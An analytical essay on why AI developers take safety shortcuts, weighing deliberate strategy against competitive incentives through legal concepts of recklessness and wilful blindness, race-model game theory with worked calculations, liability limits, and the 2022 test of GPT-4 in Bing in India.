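# Why AI developers take safety shortcuts: deliberate strategy or the product of incentives

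## The question and the five explanations

An AI developer takes a safety shortcut when it omits, shortens or weakens a test, review, safeguard or disclosure, relative to its own stated standard or common industry practice. For example, a company might release a model before its reviewers have finished, or promise documentation and publish none. Between 2022 and 2026, critics, litigants and former employees accused Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and others of taking such shortcuts. People who agree that a company took a shortcut often disagree about why. Some think somebody chose it for its effect, perhaps to impress investors or rivals, or perhaps to be able to say later that nobody had known of any danger. Others think competition and the way large companies divide up work produce shortcuts whether or not anyone wants them.

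The software industry has an older and more open tradition of haste. "Move fast and break things" was a motto at Facebook in its early years. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Facebook IPO* (2012), his letter to prospective investors, that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. He thought that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. Snopes, in *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?*, also found a clip in which a younger Zuckerberg tells a lecture hall that it is more useful to make things happen and apologise later. Facebook dropped the motto in 2014, apparently for the sake of speed rather than caution. Zuckerberg's stated reason, which Hoffmann quoted in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (2014), was that stopping to fix the bugs slowed the company down.

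Leading AI developers describe themselves as committed to safety. Google DeepMind says it takes a "holistic approach to responsibility and safety", and OpenAI says in its Charter, its public statement of principles, that it worries a race in the late stages of developing human-level AI would leave no time for adequate precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites both statements but points out that these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

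This is why the definition of a shortcut refers to a standard. A broken feature at Facebook in 2010 did not breach any promise the company had made, but a developer that promises to put safety first can be judged by that promise. Companies that promise little can be judged by industry practice, though this is a poor standard in a young field. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, observe that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. If every developer cuts its testing in the same year, none of them falls below common practice. A shortcut in this sense also need not be dangerous, because a company can skip a test that would have found nothing.

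### Recklessness and negligence

In February 2023 the journalist David Meyer announced a new era of "Big Tech recklessness" in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*. His examples included Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, but he explains the cases differently. He attributes Elon Musk's upheaval at Twitter to desperation over debt, and Meta's haste to financial trouble. He allows that the AI failures were perhaps to be expected, because such systems need contact with real people to improve. Acting out of financial desperation is different from deliberately releasing a system so that it can learn from users, and it is not obvious that both are reckless.

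Lawyers have a stricter vocabulary. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both definitions require a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

Whether someone is reckless depends largely on whether the risk is "unjustifiable." The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, quoting the Code's reporter, explains that a person serving a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. A developer who releases a model early because he fears that a worse company will otherwise release one first is in effect claiming the surgeon's excuse. Whether the excuse holds is a separate question from whether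 he knew about the risk, but arguments about AI companies often conflate the two.

There is no agreed threshold for AI. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the concepts of negligence and recklessness to the developers of AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy. It concludes that developers have a duty to test extensively before deployment to avoid negligence, but it offers no general conditions under which an agent's appetite for risk would be so unreasonable as to make its developers reckless.

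Proving that someone knew of a risk is hard, and courts have had to decide what counts as knowing. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner claimed that officials had ignored the danger that he would be assaulted, and the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two senses of recklessness. Civil law generally includes ignoring a risk so obvious that a person should have known of it, while criminal law generally requires that he did know. The Court chose the criminal sense for claims of that kind but let juries infer knowledge from circumstances, including the obviousness of the risk. Officials can rebut that inference, since people sometimes miss the obvious. The justices also noted that it is conceptually difficult to determine the state of mind of a governmental entity, as distinct from that of an official. A company with several thousand employees presents much the same difficulty. Conscious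 disregard is the useful sense of recklessness for judging whether a shortcut was deliberate, and the inquiry has to be about particular people and what they had read or heard.

### The five explanations

A *deliberate signal* is a shortcut that a developer takes so that an audience will see it and draw a conclusion from it. The audience may be rivals, investors, users or the company's own staff. For instance, a company might launch early so that investors conclude it has not fallen behind. If a company launches early to win customers and this happens to alarm its rivals, the launch is not a signal to them, because alarming them was not its purpose. Signalling theory, the study of how observable acts convey what an audience cannot observe directly, gives conditions under which such a signal is credible.

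*Deliberate ignorance* means avoiding a test or a written record so that one can later deny having known. Psychologists use the term more broadly. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) define it as the conscious choice not to seek or use information, whatever the reason. In an essay on defining the concept, Kornhauser quotes a wording that extends it to "individual or collective" choices, so it can cover a company. Kornhauser also notes that Hertwig and Engel focus mainly on cases where the information would take little money or effort to acquire. This matters here because a developer that skips a test costing millions may simply be saving money, but refusing to run a test that takes an afternoon needs another explanation.

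Wilful blindness is the legal term for deliberate ignorance. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It hired an American patent attorney to check whether it could sell the copy, but did not tell him about the copying. The attorney missed SEB's patent and cleared the product. The Supreme Court held Pentalpha liable under a test that requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, the Court reasoned that Pentalpha's only possible motive for not telling the attorney was plausible deniability. The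 AI counterpart would be a developer that commissions a safety assessment and withholds what the assessor would need to find the problem.

The Court rejected a looser test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, partly because it did not require an active effort to avoid knowing. Wilful blindness is therefore more serious than recklessness. The requirement of active effort also matters for AI companies, because the fact that nobody at a company happened to ask does not by itself mean the company chose ignorance.

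In a *knowing trade-off*, the decision-maker understands the risk and accepts it for speed, money or position in the race. Researchers who study organisational failure call someone who breaks a safety norm whenever the benefits outweigh the costs an "amoral calculator". But a person who makes a knowing trade-off need not be amoral. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a "rushed reasonable developer" who shares all the beliefs and values of a safety-minded critic and deploys anyway, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. A greedy executive and a frightened one could leave similar records of their decisions. Whether either is reckless depends on whether the risk was justifiable.

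In *organisational drift*, shortcuts accumulate through deadlines, divided responsibility and habituation, without anyone choosing the overall risk. One team trims a test to meet a date, two other teams each assume the other is running a check, and after a year nobody remembers that the practice once looked alarming. Sociologists call this habituation the normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the amoral calculator. In their account, the people involved are competent and sincerely think they are acting safely, because the organisation has given them reasons to think so. Any one of them may be negligent, or may have done nothing a court would fault.

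Much recent writing on AI leans towards drift as the explanation, without always testing it against the alternatives. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how incentives shift effort from risk assessment to functionality, and how people come to see risk assessment as a source of cost and delay. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) traces safety deficits to the structure of organisations and their incentives "rather than individual incompetence". That contrast rules out incompetence, but a competent executive could still have considered the incentives, understood the risk and chosen to take it.

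*Sincere disagreement* covers the developer who believes that the risk is small or that early release is safer. Zuckerberg's investor letter includes a general version of this view, the saying that the riskiest thing is to take no risks. Redwood Research separates two reasons a developer and a critic might disagree: they may hold different beliefs about the danger, or they may value the outcomes differently, as when the developer counts commercial gains that the critic ignores. Only a difference of belief counts as sincere disagreement here. A developer who agrees about the danger but cares more about the revenue is making a knowing trade-off. The difficult cases involve beliefs that are both sincere and profitable, because people find it easier to doubt a risk when their company would lose by taking it seriously.

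### Why "strategy or incentives" is a poor either-or

A strategy is a decision about how to respond to incentives, meaning whatever the surroundings reward. An executive who ships a model early because a competitor is about to ship is therefore following a strategy because of an incentive.

There is little doubt that the incentives exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, and that companies have weak reasons to invest in safety when the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI developers with drug companies, which also compete hard to be first to market but rarely compete by lowering safety standards, because they need a regulator's approval before they can sell and face large liabilities if they cut corners. AI developers mostly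 lack such restraints. Incentives therefore partly explain why industries differ. They are less useful for explaining why one AI company skips a review that another carries out under similar pressure, and they do not show what anyone inside either company knew.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* warns that competition may drive a race to the bottom "whether deliberate or not", which leaves the question open. That may be enough for forecasting accidents, but not for deciding whom to blame or what to change. For example, evidence of danger may change the mind of a developer who sincerely doubted it, but will do little to move one who already believed in it. Barkett and colleagues argue that extra rules do little against drift, because drift happens in companies that are following their rules.

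A more precise question is whether anyone who understood the risk chose the shortcut, and what they wanted it to achieve. If nobody chose the overall risk, the explanation is drift. If somebody chose it but honestly thought the danger was small, or that delay was more dangerous, the explanation is sincere disagreement. If somebody understood or strongly suspected the danger and went ahead, the explanation depends on their aim. It is a signal if they wanted to make an impression on an audience, deliberate ignorance if they wanted to be able to deny knowledge later, and a knowing trade-off if they only wanted to save time or money. A single case is likely to involve more than one explanation. For example, an engineer may have drifted into a thin testing routine that a vice-president then knowingly relied on.

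### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the evidence to expect if each explanation is true. The entries are inferred from the definitions and describe tendencies, so a single mismatch rarely rules out an explanation.

| Explanation | Can an audience see the shortcut? | Do written warnings exist? | Did they reach the person who decided? | Do rivals under the same pressure do the same? | What happens after exposure? |
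|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate signal | Yes, by design | Perhaps; the signal works with or without them | Probably, and he also discussed how the move would look | Not necessarily; a display that everyone makes sets nobody apart | The company defends or advertises the choice until the audience turns against it |
| Deliberate ignorance | No | Few or vague, with traces of advice not to test or not to write things down | No, because someone arranged that they would not | Only where rivals have as much to fear from knowing | The company pleads ignorance and may restrict research or record-keeping further |
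| Knowing trade-off | It need not, and secrecy often helps | Yes | Yes, and he overrode them | Many do, though leaders with other priorities may refuse | The company fixes what has become costly and repeats the shortcut when the cost falls |
| Organisational drift | Usually not; insiders may not see it as a shortcut | Scattered, low in the hierarchy, in routine language | Often not, or only in diluted form | Yes, broadly | Genuine surprise, an internal review, and relapse when deadlines return |
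| Sincere disagreement | Often, with reasons given | Yes, with replies on the merits | Yes, and he argued with them | Only those who share the belief | The company defends its judgement, then changes course if the evidence goes against it |

Some columns are more informative than others. The reaction after exposure is probably the weakest evidence, because any company in trouble will express surprise and promise a review, whatever happened beforehand. It becomes informative only over a year or two, when we can see whether the shortcut returns. The comparison with rivals is a better test of incentives. Race models, in which developers divide their effort between speed and safety while competing for a prize, make this comparison precise. If one company takes a shortcut that competitors under the same pressure do not, that pressure cannot be the whole explanation.

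Deliberate ignorance and drift are the hardest pair to tell apart, since in both the person in charge can truthfully say that nobody told him. One way to distinguish them may be to look for an act like Pentalpha's in the fryer case, where the company withheld a fact from its own attorney. In an AI company, a similar act might be an instruction to stop a study, or a lawyer's advice to keep a finding out of email. Without such an act, drift is the more natural reading.

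The table implies that a shortcut the developer keeps secret cannot be a signal to outsiders, because they cannot draw a conclusion from a test they do not know the company skipped. Accusations of signalling often overlook this. If a journalist uncovers the omission two years later, it still was not a signal unless the company expected or arranged the discovery. A secret shortcut could still convey something to the employees who know about it, for example that deadlines outrank reviews. Outsiders can notice an omitted publication if they were expecting a safety document that has not appeared. Visibility is necessary for signalling to outsiders, but it does not show that a company meant to signal, since most product launches are public and most are attempts to sell a product.

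### Weighing a single document

Investigators rarely find a memo in which someone states their reasons. More often they find something like an email, and have to judge how much it should change their view. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how to do this.

Suppose that an observer considers only two explanations for some early release, a knowing trade-off and organisational drift, and begins by thinking them equally likely. The odds are 1 to 1. Then a document surfaces: a safety researcher had warned the executive in charge, and the executive had replied with a deadline. Say that this exchange has a probability of 0.6 if the release was a knowing trade-off, because an executive who is trading safety for speed will often have received a warning and pushed past it. Say that it has a probability of 0.2 under drift. It can happen there too, for instance when the executive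 has seen forty such warnings come to nothing and no longer reads them as warnings. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

(1 / 1) × (0.6 / 0.2) = 3 / 1

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of a knowing trade-off, a probability of 75%. The email counts as evidence because it is three times as likely under a knowing trade-off as under drift. If the observer had thought that busy executives answer almost everything with a deadline, and so had put the email's probability under drift at 0.4, the odds would have been 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

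The result also depends on which explanations are compared. Suppose sincere disagreement is added as a third explanation, all three start with the same probability, and the exchange has a probability of 0.4 if the executive honestly thought the researcher was wrong. The weights are then 0.6 for the knowing trade-off, 0.2 for drift and 0.4 for sincere disagreement. The probability of the trade-off falls to 50%, with sincere disagreement at 33% and drift at 17%. A prosecutor who compares only two explanations will tend to be too sure of one of them. A second email from the same thread adds less than the first because it partly repeats the same evidence. A reply in which the executive gives his view of the danger would separate the trade-off from sincere disagreement.

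### Which cases become known

Outsiders learn about safety shortcuts mostly through leaks, lawsuits and accidents, which are not a fair sample. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical disasters because they were well documented, with the kind of records that intact organisations withhold. They acknowledge that such cases can show how failure happens but not how often. For AI companies, it is easier to argue which way the sample is biased than by how much.

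Leaks usually come from somebody who objected, so the leaked account nearly always includes a warning. Shortcuts that no employee noticed don't get leaked. Lawsuits favour evidence of warnings even more strongly. Where liability depends on knowledge or recklessness, the plaintiff's lawyers search the company's files for proof that a warning reached someone senior, and present it in court. Leaks and lawsuits are therefore both more likely to reveal the kind of evidence that a knowing trade-off leaves.

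In the invented numbers, a warning reaches the executive and he answers with a deadline in 60 of 100 knowing trade-offs and 20 of 100 cases of drift. If the public heard only of those 80 cases, 75% of the known cases would be knowing trade-offs. That percentage would be the right probability for any one known case, but anyone who applied it to the whole industry would overstate the share of knowing trade-offs, which is actually half.

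Other gaps in the evidence skew it in different directions. Successful deliberate ignorance leaves little record by design, so the known examples are likely to be the clumsy ones. Shortcuts that led to no harm mostly stay invisible, which can make the harmful ones look more foolish than they seemed beforehand. Companies' reports on their own incidents probably lean towards drift, because it is easier to admit publicly that a process failed than that the chief executive knew.

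## What models of competition predict about safety

In a race model, no developer wants a disaster, and all of them understand the odds and stand to lose if one happens. The model also leaves out malice, confusion and office politics, so if developers still cut their precautions, the race must be the cause. Race models can therefore show how much competition alone could explain, but not how much it explained at any real company.

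### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

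A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the two are equal:

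s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%; with five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

More information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. If µ is 2, so that capability counts for more relative to skimping, two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capability take complete precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 33% probability of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, because a close runner-up could overtake it by skimping a little more. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can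 be safer than private information.

### A race played in rounds

Each team in that model makes one decision, but a company that sells products decides about safety repeatedly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this as a repeated game between two developers. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. They divide each round's market, worth b, in proportion to their speeds.

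The last column of the table uses b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which appear in a later version of the game in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020).

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's payoff per round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
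| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 |

If its rival is safe, a developer earns 2.4 by being unsafe and 1 by being safe. If its rival is unsafe, the developer earns 2 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. It earns more by being unsafe in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma both players end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a single round, while two safe ones earn 1 each, because the market is the same size and the unsafe developers don't pay for precautions. These payoffs do not include any harm that results.

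Customers may react if they find out. Cimpeanu and colleagues add a probability p that a shortcut becomes public, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer now expects 2.4 × (1 − p), while a safe one still earns 1. Safety pays only if

p > 1 − 1/2.4 ≈ 58%

Nobody has a good estimate of this probability for real AI companies, but 58% seems high for a skipped test that only a few employees know about. It is more plausible for a missing safety document.

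The threshold against an unsafe rival is lower, at about 43%. A safe developer then expects a payoff of 0.6 + 2.4p, because it takes the whole market whenever its rival gets caught, and an unsafe one expects 2 × (1 − p²). If the probability of exposure is between 43% and 58%, each developer does best by doing the opposite of the other. Two identical companies facing the same incentives could therefore end up with one safe and the other unsafe. This makes comparing rivals a weaker test of incentives. A company that skips a review its competitor carries out may have different motives, or it may have the same motives and be responding to its competitor's choice.

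These payoffs leave out the final prize and the disaster. In the full game, the first developer to complete a set number of rounds wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and consider a short race of 100 rounds. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time, which makes the prize worth 150 per round. Two safe developers would get 51 each per round, including their market income. In this version, a developer caught being unsafe loses its market income but not the prize, so even one caught in every round comes out far ahead if there is no disaster.

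The risk of disaster changes the result only if it is large. Han and colleagues derive the boundaries for races in which the prize dominates. With s = 1.5, safe development spreads by itself if unsafe development leads to disaster more than 78% of the time. Between 33% and 78%, developers would do better if both were safe, but the population drifts towards unsafe development because developers copy whoever earns more. The result is the same when developers can also start safe and then repeat the rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in other repeated games.

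In the model, when the chance of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development is also better for the group. This is hard to accept for AI, because it means tolerating a 30% chance of disaster. The result depends on the assumption that the unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster but no one else is harmed. If harm to the public counted, private and collective interests would start to conflict at a much lower level of risk.

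### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a newer model in which a disaster hurts everyone. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

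They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, yet still race above it, where the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains that the others are racing anyway (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). A firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

A firm can rationally race to develop AGI even when it expects a loss, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a firm gains 40 if it develops AGI first without a catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 30% if one firm develops AGI alone, and 40% if two firms race, because they hurry. Each racing firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.4 × 100 = −28. If it drops out and its rival continues alone, its expected value is −0.3 × 100 = −30. It therefore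 keeps racing, although even the winner can expect to lose 16. If the rival stopped, the firm would also want to stop, because developing AGI alone has an expected value of −2 and abstaining has a value of 0.

An executive in this position could sincerely warn of catastrophe and still approve a faster schedule. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by the Harris School, says firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for rules while breaking its own standards may therefore be sincere. It may also want rules that keep newcomers out, and a public statement in favour of regulation fits both motives.

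*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of a terrible disaster would not make everyone stop, because the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. This holds only if a firm's decision to race doesn't change the risk. In the invented example, joining the race raises the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 40%, so the firm would drop out if the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. If the probability stayed at 30%, the firm would face the same expected loss whether it raced or not, and the size of the catastrophe would not affect its choice. A company's decision therefore depends heavily on whether it believes its own conduct affects the overall risk, and a company that wants to race will find it convenient to believe that it doesn't.

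### Whether one firm's caution spreads

According to the Harris School's account, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development. Its rivals slow down in response, and all the firms may end up better off. If so, competition does not make shortcuts inevitable, and a company that abandons a public commitment does harm beyond the loss of its own precautions.

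Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how much one firm's caution slows its rivals. In the model, three labs each put half their computing power into making their models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a scenario figure rather than an estimate. If one lab cuts this research almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three labs would lower it to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. In the model, a small act of restraint by one lab even makes its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

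Increasing safety work also has a limited effect in this model. When Gan raises every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest for commercial leadership. If the labs acted together, they would accept another month's delay in return for a 0.25% cut in accumulated hazard (roughly the sum of the monthly risks). A racing lab would require a cut of 8.3%. About 7.5 percentage points of the difference come from the contest, and 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. However, Gan assumed the speed of the race and then chose the strength of the contest to match it. The calculation therefore shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to explain such haste, but it isn't evidence that rivalry is that strong.

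Whether restraint can last also depends on how well firms can observe each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low, but if it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which firms hold back when they get too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, firms in identical circumstances may race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

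This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety, and the rival cannot reassure it by visibly slowing down. When firms can watch and respond to each other, openness lets one firm's restraint prompt another's. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines the case in which each firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described this as their own position in January 2026. In the paper's model, the race can continue until disaster if firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

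### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs its agency money or damages its reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

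Competition can increase what a firm will pay for safety, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Suppose two agencies sell fairly similar services to 1,000 customers, and each agency's costs, including accidents, are 0.4 of the highest price anyone would pay. In Tsoy's profit formula, with a middling value for how similar the services are, each earns 57.6. If one agency's safety work cuts its costs to 0.3 of that price, its profit rises to 86.0 and its rival's falls to 51.4. The agency would therefore pay up to 28.4 for the improvement. A single owner of both agencies would pay only up to 22.2, because that owner would also bear the rival's loss of 6.2.

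In Tsoy's model, the provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but the access fees it negotiates recover only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct harm to its reputation, though he reports similar results for a version in which it is liable. Mandatory minimum standards raise safety investment in his model, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

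Tsoy confines his model to lower-impact errors such as toxic output and unqualified advice, so it doesn't refute the race models, in which the first developer to arrive wins a large prize and others share the harm. It does suggest that developers are more likely to take shortcuts when testing for harms to strangers, because they have much stronger commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy paying customers.

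### Capped liability

Liability is supposed to correct this by making companies pay for harm to strangers, but it works less well for very large harms. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company's financial resources limit how much compensation victims can get from it. If a firm worth $0.8 trillion causes $5 trillion of harm, it can pay for only 16% of that harm, even if the victims win every case and take everything the firm has.

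The cap on a firm's losses affects how much it will spend on safety before any accident. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and reduces the probability of the $5 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents an expected $25 billion of harm, so it is worth buying. But the firm can lose at most $0.8 trillion, so its own expected saving is only $4 billion, and a firm that considers only money will decline. The same firm would spend up to $0.5 billion on an equally effective precaution against a $100 billion harm, because it would have to pay for all of that harm. Liability should therefore lead firms to take more care over ordinary accidents than over catastrophes, relative to the damage each would do.

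In practice, the firm's share may be well below 16%. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that victims may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their injury, and that judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier AI firms carry insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would require minimum safety measures. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check the precautions in advance, although their resources are also limited.

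### A firm with one mind

All these models treat a developer as a single agent that chooses a strategy and receives the payoffs, so read literally, they describe a deliberate trade-off. But the same outcome can arise without anyone deliberately trading safety for a better chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium by each reducing safety a little, then a little more in response to the others. Over several years, that would look much like organisational drift.

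The repeated game requires even less foresight. In the version by Han and colleagues, developers compare their earnings with another developer's and tend to copy it if it earns more, without calculating the best reply or assessing the danger. With the round payoffs above and the strength of imitation that Cimpeanu and colleagues chose, a safe developer earning 0.6 would copy an unsafe one earning 2.4 with a probability of about 86%.

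A race model treats each company as a single decision-maker, but real companies divide the payoffs among different people. A product manager may earn a bonus for an early launch, while the safety team takes the blame for a failure and shareholders bear most of the loss. None of them faces the choice that the model assigns to the company. In one company, a chief executive might calculate the risk and cut a review from six weeks to one. In another, one team might copy a competitor's shorter schedule, and a second team might shorten it again to meet a deadline. A race model gives both companies the same payoffs and predicts the same shortcut, so it can't show whether the shortcut was a deliberate trade-off or the unplanned result of separate decisions.

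## Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat, 2022–2023

Race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker, but two companies were behind Bing Chat. OpenAI built the underlying language model, GPT-4, and Microsoft, its largest investor, put it into the Bing search engine. In its submission to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021. If a model passed certain capability thresholds, the board was to review it before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a search engine.

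### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave Bing users in India a version of GPT-4, then unreleased, before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent and wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably" as the technology grew more powerful. Her worry looks reasonable, since people at OpenAI later disagreed about whether another model needed the board's review.

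The India test was a safety shortcut by the companies' own rule. It is much harder to call it reckless, because recklessness requires a substantial risk, and even Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called as their witness, did not claim there was one.

It is also unclear how much a review would have found. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors until November 2023, said in a video deposition that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, covering the trial for The Verge, reported her saying that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A slapdash review in 2022 might have passed the model anyway, but it would have left a record of who examined the model and what they concluded.

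OpenAI's directors heard about the test by chance. According to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

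CryptoRank calls the test one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023, but the testimony suggests that it played a modest part. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley told the jury by video that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She also spoke of repeated crises. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

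Altman's silence about the India test is weak evidence that he was hiding that test in particular, because he may have told his directors little about anything. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. He may have kept the board uninformed deliberately to avoid oversight, as the directors came to suspect, but that would be a general habit and not a decision about India.

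Microsoft has given two accounts of the test. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, company spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had. The false denial could have been deliberate, or Shaw may not have been told that the tests used GPT-4. Robertson and colleagues noted that, at the trial, Microsoft's lawyers asked one witness after another to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. The India test is an awkward exception because Microsoft ran it.

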